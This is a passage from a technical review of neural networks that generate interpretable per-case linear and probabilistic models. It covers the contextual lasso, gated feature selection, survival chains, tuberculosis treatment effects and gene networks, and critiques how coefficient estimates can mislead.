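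The matrix is optional. Deuschel and colleagues use the identity matrix in their own model, so their network outputs every coefficient directly, with an L1 penalty to restrain it. *Learning to estimate sample-specific transcriptional networks for 7,000 tumors* (2025) restricts the network by building each tumour's model from a shared set of "archetypes", to reduce the variance of the network's output and make the differences between tumours easier to explain.

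### A few contexts with learned boundaries

A stricter approach assigns each case to one of a few contexts and uses the same linear model for all cases in a context, with no blending. One existing statistical method for finding such groups is model-based recursive partitioning. As Yao and colleagues describe it, the algorithm fits one model, tests whether its coefficients are unstable across the possible context variables, splits the data on the variable with the strongest instability, and repeats these steps within each part.

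Kiatsupaibul and Chansiripas (2026), in *Neural Network Models for Contextual Regression*, train one small network to learn both the boundaries between contexts and the linear model for each. Their example is the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen from light that passes through the skin. A standard device uses one regression for everyone and is less accurate on darker skin. A contextual device could measure skin shade from the same light and switch between regressions. The analyst chooses the context variable and the number of contexts, and training finds the cut points.

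The network adds up differences between neighbouring models. In the invented example from the background section, the wealth score is $2+2x$ in villages and $8-2x$ in towns, where $x$ is 1 for households with chickens. Let the context be population density. One part of the network computes $2+2x$ for every household. Another computes the difference, $6-4x$, and is active only above a certain density. A household in a town therefore gets

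$$(2+2x)+(6-4x)=8-2x .$$

A third context would add another difference above a second cut point.

Two standard kinds of unit are enough to build this. A step unit outputs 1 below the cut point and 0 above it. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. A difference such as $6-4x$ can be negative, so one ReLU computes the difference plus a large constant, a second computes the constant alone, and the output layer subtracts the second from the first. Below the cut point, the step unit adds a large negative number to the inputs of both ReLUs, so both output zero. Kiatsupaibul and Chansiripas prove that a network of this form can reproduce any such set of linear models exactly, as long as the attributes and the context variable are bounded.

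The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may find others. The trained version also uses smooth sigmoid functions instead of steps, so the switch between models can be gradual near a cut point.

Kiatsupaibul and Chansiripas tested the design on 50 simulated data sets, each with three contexts, one attribute and very little noise. Their 37-parameter network had a similar median error to an ordinary network of the same size, but a lower mean error and less variation between data sets. An ordinary network with 67 parameters had the lowest error of all, so adding 30 parameters helped more than the structure did. They compared only prediction errors. Comparing the learned cut points and slopes with the true ones would test more directly whether the trained network can be read as three linear models.

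### Exact zeros with the contextual lasso

Even a single generated model is hard to read if it uses 65 attributes. An L1 penalty on the generated coefficients, like the one in mesomorphic networks, makes many of them small but rarely exactly zero. If the penalty excludes the intercept, it can also lead the network to put the prediction there. Sparse dictionary vectors do not solve the problem either. *The Contextual Lasso* (Thompson, Dezfouli and Kohn, 2023) points out that their combination need not be sparse. If 16 vectors each used four attributes and had none in common, a combination of all of them would use 64.

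The contextual lasso sets a budget $\tau$ for the average size of the coefficients:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\bigl(w_\phi(c_i)\cdot x_i,\ y_i\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert w_\phi(c_i)\rVert_1\le\tau ,$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction error and $\phi$ stands for the network's weights. Since the budget applies to the average, a case with several relevant attributes can use more of it than a case with none.

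To meet the budget, the network has a final layer that replaces the raw coefficients by the closest ones, in squared distance, that satisfy the constraint. The solution is to move every raw coefficient towards zero by the same amount $\kappa$, and to stop at zero:

$$w_{ij}=\operatorname{sign}(\eta_{ij})\,\max\bigl(|\eta_{ij}|-\kappa,\ 0\bigr),$$

where $\eta_{ij}$ is the raw coefficient of attribute $j$ for case $i$. Suppose the raw coefficients are $(2.5,\ 0.3,\,-1)$ for one case and $(0.4,\,-0.2,\ 2)$ for another. Their absolute values add up to 3.8 and 2.6, an average of 3.2. If the budget is 2, the right threshold is $\kappa=0.5$, which gives $(2,\ 0,\,-0.5)$ and $(0,\ 0,\ 1.5)$, with sums of 2.5 and 1.5. After training, $\kappa$ stays fixed, so a new case's coefficients do not depend on which other cases the system happens to process with it.

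The threshold also shrinks the coefficients that it does not set to zero. Thompson and colleagues offer a correction that mixes these shrunken coefficients with those from an unpenalised fit on the selected attributes.

They tested the method on 19,375 energy readings from a house in Belgium. The 25 attributes were indoor temperatures and humidities and the local weather, and the context was the month, the day of the week, the hour and whether it was a weekend. The loss in the table is relative to a constant prediction, so lower is better:

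| Model | Relative loss | Average number of attributes used |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso with fixed coefficients | 0.690 | 11.6 |
| Deep network | 0.433 | 25 |
| Generated linear model without a budget | 0.387 | 25 |
| Contextual lasso | 0.356 | 2.8 |

The contextual lasso was the most accurate and used the fewest attributes. Between 10 pm and 6 am, the typical generated model had no attributes, only an intercept. Thompson and colleagues explain that little happens in the house at night, so the indoor sensors are irrelevant.

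A second test, on 5,875 observations of 42 people with Parkinson's disease, is harder to interpret. Age and sex were the context, and 16 voice measurements were the attributes. A version of the contextual lasso for grouped attributes had a relative loss of 0.113, compared with 0.367 for a deep network, and used an average of 1.6 voice measurements. But Thompson and colleagues divided the observations at random, so the same people could appear in both the training and the test data. Age and sex nearly identify individuals in a group of 42, so the network may have learned each patient's usual score. A test on new patients would be needed to rule that out.

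### Learned gates: LSPIN and LLSPIN

Another way to obtain exact zeros is to multiply each attribute by a gate between 0 and 1. Yang, Lindenbaum and Kluger (2021), in *Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data*, designed such gates for data sets with thousands of attributes and few cases. Their system, LSPIN, has a gating network that reads the whole row and outputs a number $\mu_j$ between −1 and 1 for each attribute. During training, the gate is

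$$g_j=\max\bigl(0,\ \min(1,\ 0.5+\mu_j+\varepsilon_j)\bigr),$$

where $\varepsilon_j$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A second network $f$ predicts the outcome from the gated attributes. Training minimises the average over cases and noise of

$$\ell\bigl(f(x_i\odot g_i),\ y_i\bigr)+\lambda_1\lVert g_i\rVert_0+\lambda_2\sum_{k}S_{ik}\,\lVert g_i-g_k\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies each attribute by its gate, $\lVert g_i\rVert_0$ counts the nonzero gates, and $S_{ik}$ is large when cases $i$ and $k$ are similar. The last term therefore encourages similar cases to use the same attributes.

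A count of open gates jumps between whole numbers, so gradient methods cannot minimise it directly. With the noise, each gate is open with probability $\Phi\bigl((\mu_j+0.5)/\sigma\bigr)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Gradient methods can minimise this probability because it changes smoothly with $\mu_j$. After training, the system drops the noise, and every gate with $\mu_j\le-0.5$ is exactly zero. Most gates end up at 0 or 1, because noise changes them least when $\mu_j$ is close to −1 or 1.

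LLSPIN is the version in which $f$ is linear:

$$s(x)=b+\sum_j w_j\,g_j(x)\,x_j .$$

The coefficients $w_j$ are the same for every case and only the gates vary, so a generated coefficient $w_jg_j(x)$ can lie anywhere between zero and $w_j$ but cannot change sign. In the chicken example, LLSPIN cannot give chickens a coefficient of +2 in villages and −2 in towns. It could still predict all four averages correctly, with an intercept of 2 and coefficients of 2 for chickens and 6 for towns. For a town household with chickens, it would close the gate for chickens and open the gate for towns two-thirds of the way, which gives $2+0+4=6$. A reader would conclude that chickens make no difference in towns, although they lower the score there by 2.

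Yang and colleagues compared 13 methods on six classification problems with between 2,000 and 5,748 attributes. LLSPIN had the highest accuracy on four of them and beat the nonlinear LSPIN on all six. On a problem with four classes and 136 training cases, it classified 93% of the test cases correctly with a median of 6 attributes. The lasso reached 88% with 49 attributes, and an ordinary neural network reached 63%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a linear predictor overfits less when cases are scarce. LLSPIN did less well on the Belgian energy data, where Thompson and colleagues found that it used 24.5 of the 25 attributes and had a relative loss of 0.639, barely better than the ordinary lasso.

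On images of handwritten digits, with each pixel as an attribute, the stability term cut the sensitivity of LLSPIN's explanations to small changes in the image from 0.294 to 0.098. Accuracy fell only from 98.3% to 98.2%.

A prediction can depend on many attributes even when few gates are open. On the same four-class problem, LSPIN was 90% accurate with a median of one attribute selected out of 5,748. However, its gating network took all 5,748 attributes as input, and the choice of which gate to open can itself carry information about the class. Yang and colleagues suspect that TabNet, a competing method, encodes its predictions in this way, but their own gates could do the same.

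In *Contextual Feature Selection with Conditional Stochastic Gates*, Sristi, Lindenbaum and colleagues (2023) give the gating network only separate context variables, so the gates cannot pass on information from the closed attributes. A weighted version also generates a multiplier for each attribute, so effects can change sign. In house-price data with location as the context, a subway raised prices in the city centre and lowered them on the outskirts.

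The weighted version explained 53% of the variance in those prices with an average of 4.4 attributes, and the contextual lasso explained 46% with 5.4. Gates without multipliers explained 40% with only 2.7. Sristi and colleagues attribute some of the contextual lasso's difficulties to the shrinkage of its coefficients. However, their gates can also feed a nonlinear network, in which case the user can see which attributes the system selected but has no linear model to read.

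## Generated probability models for survival, treatment and networks of variables

The generated models described so far each predict one outcome, such as a wealth score or whether a household is poor. But the $P(y\mid x,\theta)$ in a contextual explanation network can be any probability model with adjustable coefficients, including one for many related outcomes. For example, a doctor may want to know when a patient is likely to die, and a biologist may want to know which genes in a tumour depend on each other.

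### Survival as a chain of outcomes

Al-Shedivat and colleagues predict survival by dividing time into $m$ intervals and giving each an outcome $y^t$, which is 1 if the patient has died by interval $t$ and 0 if the patient is still alive. A separate logistic regression for each interval could give contradictory probabilities, such as a 40% chance of being dead by week 10 and a 30% chance by week 11.

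A conditional random field avoids this by predicting the whole sequence. It gives every possible combination of outcomes a weight that depends on the attributes, and divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. Each weight is a product of factors that involve only a few outcomes. Here the outcomes form a chain, so the factors link only neighbouring intervals:

$$P(y^1,\dots,y^m\mid x,\theta^1,\dots,\theta^m)=\frac1Z\exp\Bigl\{\sum_{t=1}^{m}y^t\,(\theta^t\cdot x)+\sum_{t=1}^{m-1}\omega(y^t,y^{t+1})\Bigr\}.$$

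The vector $\theta^t$ holds the coefficients for interval $t$, and $Z$ is the sum of the weights. Setting $\omega(1,0)=-\infty$ gives a weight of zero to any sequence in which a dead patient comes back to life. Training sets the other three values of $\omega$, which are zero in the following example.

Three intervals allow eight sequences, of which only four are permitted. Suppose that a patient's scores $\theta^t\cdot x$ are −1, −0.5 and 0.5:

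| Sequence | Meaning | Sum of scores | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | Survives all three intervals | 0 | 1.00 | 24.9% |
| 0, 0, 1 | Dies in the third | 0.5 | 1.65 | 41.0% |
| 0, 1, 1 | Dies in the second | 0 | 1.00 | 24.9% |
| 1, 1, 1 | Dies in the first | −1 | 0.37 | 9.2% |

Many patients leave a study alive, so their time of death is unknown. A patient last seen alive at the end of the first interval could have followed any sequence except the last. Training therefore raises the total probability of the other three sequences, which is 90.8% in this example.

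The score for an interval is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of dying in that interval to the probability of dying in the next one or, for the last interval, to the probability of surviving. If an attribute adds 0.5 to the third score alone, the chance of surviving falls from 25% to 17%, and the chance of dying in the first interval rises from 9.2% to 10.2%, even though the first interval's coefficients have not changed. An interval's coefficient is therefore not the attribute's effect on the risk of dying in that interval.

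Other researchers had proposed this chain in 2011 with the same coefficients for every patient. Al-Shedivat and colleagues generate them with a recurrent network, which works through a sequence step by step and carries a summary $h^t$ from each step to the next. At each interval it blends the vectors of a dictionary:

$$h^t=\mathrm{RNN}(h^{t-1},c),\qquad \theta^t=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k(h^t)\,\theta_k .$$

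A penalty on $\lVert\theta^{t+1}-\theta^t\rVert^2$ discourages the coefficients from jumping between neighbouring intervals.

### Two tests on seriously ill patients

The first test used SUPPORT2, a data set of 9,105 critically ill patients from five American medical centres. Al-Shedivat and colleagues used 50 variables as both context and attributes and divided three years into 156 weeks. The second test used data on 4,000 intensive care patients from the PhysioNet 2012 challenge and divided time into 60 one-day intervals. The context was 48 hours of measurements of 37 variables, and the attributes, according to the main text, were the last available value of each variable.

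The table gives the percentage of patients whose survival each model predicted correctly at the times by which 25%, 50% and 75% of the patients had died or reached the end of their follow-up.

| Model | SUPPORT2: 25% | 50% | 75% | PhysioNet: 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox regression | 84.1 | 73.7 | 47.6 | 93.0 | 69.6 | 49.1 |
| Random field with fixed coefficients | 84.4 | 89.3 | 79.2 | 93.2 | 85.1 | 65.6 |
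| Random field on a deep network's features | 87.7 | 89.6 | 80.1 | 93.9 | 86.3 | 68.1 |
| Random field with generated coefficients | 85.5 | 90.8 | 81.9 | 94.8 | 87.5 | 70.1 |

Cox regression, the classical method, assumes that each attribute multiplies the risk of death by the same factor at all times. Most of the improvement over Cox regression comes from the chain, and less comes from generating the coefficients. At the median time on SUPPORT2, the chain with fixed coefficients gains 15.6 percentage points over Cox regression, and generating the coefficients adds another 1.5. On PhysioNet the gains are 15.5 and 2.4 points.

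The third model in the table applies its coefficients to a deep network's internal features, which have no readable meaning. The readable version is more accurate at five of the six times, so readability sacrificed little accuracy here. It is 2.2 points behind at the earliest time on SUPPORT2.

### A variable that leaked the outcome

Al-Shedivat and colleagues plotted a patient's coefficients week by week and noticed a suspicious variable, `hospdead`. It records whether the patient died in hospital, so it reveals part of the outcome the model is meant to predict. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *SUPPORT2* (2023) lists it as an outcome to predict. The researchers removed the variable. Its inclusion would have been much harder to detect in a network without readable coefficients.

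But the published charts for two patients show other leaks among the most influential variables. One is the number of days from study entry to discharge, which nobody knows on the day a patient enters. Two more describe the patient's condition two months later. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's guide to the data, these come from a five-level scale whose fifth level means that the patient died within two months. A patient recorded as in a coma at two months, for instance, must therefore have survived that long.

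The reported accuracies therefore overstate how well the model could forecast survival from what doctors know at the start. The comparison between models is less affected, since all of them received the same attributes. Readable coefficients helped expose one leak, but finding the rest required checking when the hospital recorded each variable.

### Independences that the generator cannot remove

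Some assumptions of the generated model carry over to the whole system, however powerful the generator. Al-Shedivat and colleagues prove that if the generated coefficients are independent of each other given the context, the full system keeps every conditional independence that the generated model assumes. Two outcomes are conditionally independent if, once we know certain other facts, learning one does not help to predict the other.

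Suppose a chain predicts whether a patient with a chronic illness will be in hospital in each of the next 12 months. If the chain links only neighbouring months, then once we know the patient's state in June, their state in May cannot change the forecast for July. But patients who were in hospital in both May and June may be more likely to be there in July than patients who were there only in June. The system cannot represent this, whatever scan or medical record the generator receives.

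This restriction has no drawback for survival, because a patient's current state determines either the past or the future. A patient who is alive in week 10 was alive in all earlier weeks, and one who is dead will be dead in all later weeks.

With a deterministic generator the result is immediate, because fixing the context fixes the coefficients and leaves only the small model. Al-Shedivat and colleagues also extend it to generators that choose at random between several complete coefficient vectors, but there it fails. Suppose the generator gives equal probability to two small models. In one, each of two complications has a 90% chance, independently of the other. In the other model, each has a 10% chance. The chance of both complications is then

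$$0.5\times0.9^2+0.5\times0.1^2=41\%,$$

but each has an overall chance of 50%, so independence would require 25%. The result does not apply because the coefficients for the two complications are high together or low together.

The proof also assumes that each factor is normalised separately. In a conditional random field, all the coefficients enter the common total $Z$, which can create new dependencies when the generator outputs a real distribution. This does not affect the survival experiments, which used a deterministic generator.

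### Treatment effects in tuberculosis

Returning to a single outcome, Wu, Ellington and colleagues (2024), in *Patient-Specific Models of Treatment Effects Explain Heterogeneity in Tuberculosis*, take the drugs that patients received as the attributes. The context is everything else on record, including other illnesses, age, employment and imaging. The model for the log-odds of death has three parts:

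$$\log\frac{P(\text{death})}{1-P(\text{death})}=x\cdot\beta+x\cdot\beta(c)+\mu(c).$$

The vector $\beta$ holds each drug's common effect, $\beta(c)$ holds the part of the effect that varies with the context, and $\mu(c)$ is the direct effect of the context. As an invented example, suppose a drug has a common effect of −0.5, anaemia changes this effect by +0.4, and anaemia itself adds 0.8 to the log-odds of death. The drug multiplies the odds of death by $e^{-0.5}\approx0.61$ in patients without anaemia and by $e^{-0.1}\approx0.90$ in patients with it. Anaemic patients are at higher risk with or without the drug, and they benefit less from it.

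Moving a constant between $\beta$ and $\beta(c)$ does not change the predictions, so the split between them needs a convention. Wu and colleagues estimate both on centred data.

They used records of more than 3,000 patients from TB Portals, a database of the US National Institutes of Health:

| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, drugs only | 80.3% | 19.3% |
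| Boosted decision trees, drugs only | 80.7% | 19.9% |
| Logistic regression, drugs and context | 82.8% | 34.4% |
| Boosted decision trees, drugs and context | 83.4% | 35.8% |
| Generated logistic regression | 83.7% | 38.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from including the context at all. Generating the drug coefficients raises overall accuracy by 0.9 points over a logistic regression with the same information, and by 0.3 points over the trees. Wu and colleagues give no margins of error for these differences.

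To find which drug effects vary with context, the researchers refitted the model to many random resamples of the data. For each pair of context variable and drug, they tested whether the drug's coefficient differed between the low and high ends of the variable's range. Anaemia appeared to change the effects of several drugs, including pyrazinamide, and age at onset changed those of kanamycin and the fluoroquinolones. HIV status affected the results for terizidone.

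The test assumes that an effect only rises or only falls along the range, so it could miss a drug that works worst in both the youngest and the oldest patients. The significance levels may also be unreliable. If the t-tests treat the resampled estimates as independent observations, running more resamples will make almost any difference look significant, even without new patients.

### When a treatment coefficient is causal

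Doctors do not choose drugs at random. Suppose that a drug does nothing, and that doctors give it to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. If the two groups are equally large and have death rates of 40% and 10%, the death rates with and without the drug are

$$0.8\times40\%+0.2\times10\%=34\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.2\times40\%+0.8\times10\%=16\%.$$

A logistic regression that omits severity gives this ineffective drug a coefficient of about +1.0. If severity is part of the context, $\mu(c)$ can account for it and the drug's coefficient can fall to zero.

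Yao and colleagues call the condition that rules out such errors "no unmeasured confounding", which means that the context contains everything that influences both the choice of drug and the outcome. The context must also describe patients before treatment, since adjusting for a consequence of the drug can hide part of the drug's effect. Finally, patients with similar contexts must have received different treatments, because otherwise the network can only extrapolate.

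A model can be highly accurate even when these conditions do not hold. For example, it can predict deaths very well by using the prescription of a strong drug as a sign of severe illness. A randomised trial assigns the drug by chance, so severity cannot influence who gets it. Wu and colleagues used observational records, so their results are better suited to suggesting which patient groups a trial should compare than to choosing a drug for a patient.

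### Modelling doctors' decisions

Deuschel and colleagues model the prescriptions themselves. In Contextualized Policy Recovery, the outcome $a_t$ is a doctor's decision on day $t$, the attributes $x_t$ are the latest measurements, and the context is the patient's earlier history:

$$P(a_t=1\mid\text{history},x_t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta_t\cdot x_t}},\qquad \theta_t=g(x_1,a_1,\dots,x_{t-1},a_{t-1}).$$

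Here $\theta_t$ includes an intercept. Because $g$ is a recurrent network, the same temperature can affect the prediction differently depending on what has already happened to the patient.

One test covered 4,195 intensive-care patients over up to six days. The task was to predict whether doctors prescribed antibiotics, from seven measurements such as temperature, white blood cell count and creatinine, a marker of kidney function. The other covered 1,605 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease, and the task was to predict whether doctors ordered a brain scan at each visit. The table gives the AUC in per cent:

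| Model | Antibiotics | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 57 | 66 |
| Recurrent decision tree (POETREE) | 68 | 62 |
| Contextualized Policy Recovery | 82 | 72 |
| Black-box recurrent networks | 83–84 | 71–72 |

For the scans, an analyst could do nearly as well as the generated model by fitting a separate logistic regression for each combination of context values, which scored 71. That approach fails once the context includes a continuous variable such as age, but the generated model can use such variables, and adding age and sex raised its score to 76.

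For the antibiotics, the coefficients form three clusters. One is the first day, when every patient gets the same model because there is no history. Of the other two, one consists almost entirely of cases (99.8%) in which the patient had received antibiotics the day before, and the other of cases (99.3%) in which the patient had not. These two differ most in the intercept, which is positive in the cluster with prior antibiotics and negative in the other.

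Much of the accuracy may therefore come from doctors' tendency to continue what they did yesterday. Of the 2,938 patients whom Deuschel and colleagues grouped by their first four days, 1,707 received antibiotics throughout and 384 never did. The comparison does not include a rule that repeats yesterday's decision, or a logistic regression with yesterday's prescription as an attribute. Either would show how much the changing coefficients add.

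The other coefficients are more informative about medical judgement. For patients already on antibiotics, high creatinine lowers the probability that the treatment continues. Deuschel and colleagues suggest that doctors are watching for kidney damage, a known side effect. This is plausible, but the doctors may have reacted to something missing from the data that accompanies high creatinine. Researchers could test the explanation by showing doctors pairs of case descriptions that differ only in the creatinine value. Even if the explanation held up, the coefficient would describe why doctors stop antibiotics, not whether stopping helps the patient.

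A second version makes the influence of the past readable too. It replaces the intercept by a running sum,

$$\mu_t=\alpha\,\beta_{t-1}\cdot(x_{t-1},a_{t-1})+(1-\alpha)\,\mu_{t-1},$$

in which each earlier day's measurements and decision make their own contribution. With $\alpha=0.5$, yesterday's term has a weight of 0.5 and the previous day's 0.25. A reader could then see yesterday's prescription in the sum instead of having to infer it from the intercept. The AUC for antibiotics falls to 79–80, and for brain scans it stays at 72.

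### Networks of genes

In a network of variables there is no single outcome, and each variable helps to predict the others. Suppose that gene A regulates genes B and C. Since B and C rise and fall together, a correlation network links them. A Markov network links two variables only if they still depend on each other after accounting for all the rest, so it omits the link between B and C as long as A is among the measured genes. A third type, the neighbourhood network, predicts each variable from the others by a linear regression:

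$$\hat x_j=\sum_{i\ne j}\theta_{ij}(c)\,x_i .$$

*Learning to estimate sample-specific transcriptional networks for 7,000 tumors* generates all three types of network by blending a set of archetypal networks. The paper shows why context matters by simulating two variables whose correlation equals the context value, which is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. A single network fitted to all the data gives a correlation near zero, because the positive and negative cases cancel out. The contextual version recovered the correlations from as little as one observation per context, but only when there were many contexts. With few contexts, it could do worse than a single network or separate networks.

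The real data were 7,997 tissue samples covering 25 types of cancer. The context included clinical information, the mix of cells in the sample and the tumour's mutations. To limit the computation, the researchers compressed the gene measurements into 50 combinations called metagenes, which keep 79% of the variance. The links therefore connect combinations of many genes, and a reader cannot trace one to a particular pair. The table gives the mean squared error on new samples:

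| Networks | Markov | Neighbourhood | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all samples | 0.985 | 0.984 | 0.963 |
| One per type of cancer | 0.368 | 0.351 | 0.673 |
| One generated per sample | 0.322 | 0.296 | 0.529 |

A single network does poorly partly because the compression method, principal component analysis, produces metagenes that are uncorrelated across the training samples, so a single linear network has almost no correlations to model. Separate networks for each cancer are a fairer comparison, and the generated networks have errors 12% to 21% lower than those. The generated networks help most where data are scarce. One rare kidney cancer had only 75 training samples, far too few to estimate the 2,500 coefficients of a separate network. The generator also reduced the error for 22 of the 25 cancers when its training data included no samples of that cancer.

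The networks also helped predict how long patients survived. The concordance index, roughly the share of patient pairs that a model ranks in the right order, was 0.647 with the networks and 0.620 with gene activity. But each network is computed from the context alone, which includes clinical facts and mutations that the gene-activity model did not receive. A survival model given the context directly would show whether the networks add anything.

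The same caution applies to the subtypes that the researchers derived by grouping similar networks. In thyroid cancer, two of the groups had no recorded deaths. They differed mainly in demographic reporting, and one consisted almost entirely of patients whose race was not recorded. The generator had apparently encoded missing demographic data as a difference in gene regulation.

These three types of network have no causal arrows. NOTMAD, a method from 2021, generates Bayesian networks instead, in which arrows point from some variables to others and never form a loop. Blending makes this harder, because one archetype may have an arrow from A to B and another an arrow from B to A. Neither contains a loop, but their average does. NOTMAD therefore adds a smooth penalty for loops in the blended network and uses it to train the generator. A standard measure of loops in a network of $p$ variables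 with coefficient matrix $W$ is

$$h(W)=\operatorname{tr}\bigl(e^{W\circ W}\bigr)-p ,$$

where $W\circ W$ squares each coefficient and $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the diagonal of the matrix exponential. It is zero exactly when there are no loops. For two variables with arrows of strength 0.5 in both directions, it is 0.063. When the researchers applied NOTMAD to cancer, differences between patients' gene networks corresponded to differences in the structure of their tumours.

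*Instance Specific Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (2022), which also learns networks for individual cases, notes that an arrow in a Bayesian network can be read as a cause only under certain assumptions. One common assumption is that no unmeasured variable influences two of the measured ones. If gene A influences genes B and C but is missing from the data, an arrow may join B and C although neither affects the other. The arrow's direction can also be arbitrary. For two normally distributed variables, an arrow from B to C fits the data exactly as well as one from C to B. Biologists can test whether B affects C by switching off gene B in the laboratory and measuring whether C changes, which is practical for a cell line but not for thousands of patients' tumours.

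## How accurate predictions can come with meaningless coefficients

Researchers can check a network's predictions against observed outcomes, but outside simulations they don't know the true coefficients, so they can't check the generated ones the same way. A network that predicts well can still generate meaningless coefficients, because many sets of coefficients can give the same prediction and training may produce a misleading one. The context alone may also be enough to predict the outcome, in which case the attributes need not contribute to the prediction.

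### Many coefficients for one prediction

Suppose the outcome is exactly $x_1+3x_2$ and the network uses each table row as both context and attributes. For the row $(2,\ 4)$, the correct prediction is 14. Hammer and colleagues point out that the coefficients 7 and 0 produce this prediction just as well as the true ones, 1 and 3. The coefficients 0 and 3.5 also produce it, as does an intercept of 14 with both coefficients at zero. The last column of the table gives the sum of the absolute values of the intercept and coefficients, which an L1 penalty keeps small.

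| Intercept | Coefficients | Contributions | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 12 | 4 |
| 0 | 7 and 0 | 14 and 0 | 7 |
| 0 | 0 and 3.5 | 0 and 14 | 3.5 |
| 14 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 14 |

The contributions are as ambiguous as the coefficients, and more data do not help if every row is its own context. The network could output $w_1=(x_1+3x_2)/x_1$ and $w_2=0$ for every row in which $x_1$ is not zero and still predict perfectly on any test set. A context that is separate from the attributes can remove the ambiguity when several rows share it. Suppose three households share a satellite image, have the attributes $(2,\ 4)$, $(3,\ 4)$ and $(2,\ 5)$, and have outcomes of 14, 15 and 17. Comparing the first two gives $w_1=1$, comparing the first and third gives $w_2=3$, and the intercept must then be zero.

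Few households share exactly the same image, so in practice something has to tie similar cases together. *Localized Lasso for High-Dimensional Regression* (2016) fits a separate coefficient vector $w_i$ to every case, with no network, and therefore needs an explicit penalty:

$$\lambda_1\sum_{i,j} r_{ij}\,\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert_2+\lambda_2\sum_i\lVert w_i\rVert_1^2 ,$$

where $r_{ij}$ is positive for pairs of cases that should have similar models. The first term draws their coefficients together, and a large $\lambda_1$ in effect sorts the cases into clusters. In the example, that term would single out 1 and 3, because no other coefficients fit every row without changing from row to row.

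Statisticians have also restricted the form of the coefficients. *Flexible generalized varying coefficient regression models* (2012) allows a variable to be an attribute and also modify the coefficients of other variables, but a continuous variable cannot modify its own coefficient. This rules out $(x_1+3x_2)/x_1$ as the coefficient of $x_1$. Further constraints determine how a product such as $x_1x_2$ is divided between the terms for $x_1$ and $x_2$, which LocalGLMnet does not specify.

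A mesomorphic network has no such constraints. Kadra and colleagues expected theirs to generate similar linear models for neighbouring cases anyway, and on the half-moon data it did so to some extent. But the training loss does not reward this similarity, and its L1 penalty can work against it.

### Which coefficients an L1 penalty favours

In the formula that Kadra and colleagues give, the penalty covers the intercept as well as the coefficients. The intercept acts like the coefficient of an extra input that always equals 1, so let $z=(1,x_1,\dots,x_p)$ and let $w$ include the intercept. For a fixed prediction $s$,

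$$|s|=\Bigl|\sum_j w_jz_j\Bigr|\le\sum_j|w_j|\,|z_j|\le\max_j|z_j|\,\sum_j|w_j| ,
\qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_j|w_j|\ge\frac{|s|}{\max_j|z_j|} .$$

The sum reaches this minimum only if all the weight is on the input with the largest absolute value, or on several inputs tied for largest. For the row $(2,\ 4)$, the inputs are 1, 2 and 4, so putting all the weight on the second attribute gives the minimum sum, $14/4=3.5$.

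Hammer and colleagues argue that the penalty pushes the network to put the whole prediction on one coefficient, and the derivation supports them. However, the penalty would discourage their example of 7 and 0, because it is 7 for those coefficients and 4 for the true ones.

The favoured input may have no effect on the outcome. If the row had a third, irrelevant attribute with a value of 10, the solution with the lowest penalty would be a coefficient of 1.4 on that attribute and zero on everything else. With standardised data, the largest attribute is the one in which the case is most unusual. If a bank customer had an average income and an extraordinary number of phone calls, the model could attribute the whole prediction to the calls.

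If every attribute is within one standard deviation of its average, the intercept is the largest input. For independent, normally distributed attributes, this happens in 47% of cases when there are two attributes and 2% when there are ten.

The derivation describes the solution that the penalty favours, but a trained network may not reach it. Which input is largest can change abruptly between similar rows, and a smooth network cannot match such jumps exactly.

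### A network that relied on its intercept

Hammer and colleagues tested a mesomorphic network on simulated data with a known formula,

$$y=1+x_1+x_2+x_1x_2+\varepsilon ,$$

where both attributes have a standard normal distribution and the noise $\varepsilon$ has a variance of 0.01. They used 2,000 cases for training and an L1 penalty with $\lambda=0.01$, and tried two kinds of coefficient generator. The table shows the results for one test case, with $x_1=-0.0951$ and $x_2=-0.3330$. The true coefficients here are the slopes of the formula at that point, $1+x_2$ and $1+x_1$, with the intercept that makes the line pass through the right value.

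| | True value | Multilayer generator | Residual generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.888 |
| Coefficient of $x_1$ | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.488 |
| Coefficient of $x_2$ | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.702 |
| Mean squared error on all test cases | 0.0100 | 0.0115 | 0.0444 |

The multilayer generator behaves as the derivation predicts. Both attributes are smaller than 1 in absolute value, so the intercept should account for the whole prediction. The intercept is 0.593, and the outcome without noise would be 0.604. The absolute values of the generated intercept and coefficients add up to 0.607, compared with 2.540 for the true ones. Multiplied by $\lambda$, this difference lowers the training loss for this case by 0.019, nearly twice the noise variance.

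The network as a whole clearly uses both attributes, since its mean squared error is 0.0115 and a constant prediction's would be about 3. Yet a reader of these coefficients would conclude that neither attribute matters for this case, because a change in $x_1$ changes the prediction through the intercept.

The residual generator's coefficients are only 22% to 27% too small, but its test error is almost four times the collapsed network's. An analyst who chose between the two by test error would choose the collapsed network, whose coefficients are useless. Even the version that Hammer and colleagues repaired by adding a penalty had a slightly higher error (0.0118) than the collapsed network.

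The published coefficients are for one case and one random seed, and both attributes of that case are small. The derivation implies that for a case with $x_1=2$ and a small $x_2$, the weight moves to $x_1$. Coefficients for such cases would show whether the network was adjusting to the penalty in each case or had learned to use the intercept for all of them.

### When the context already reveals the outcome

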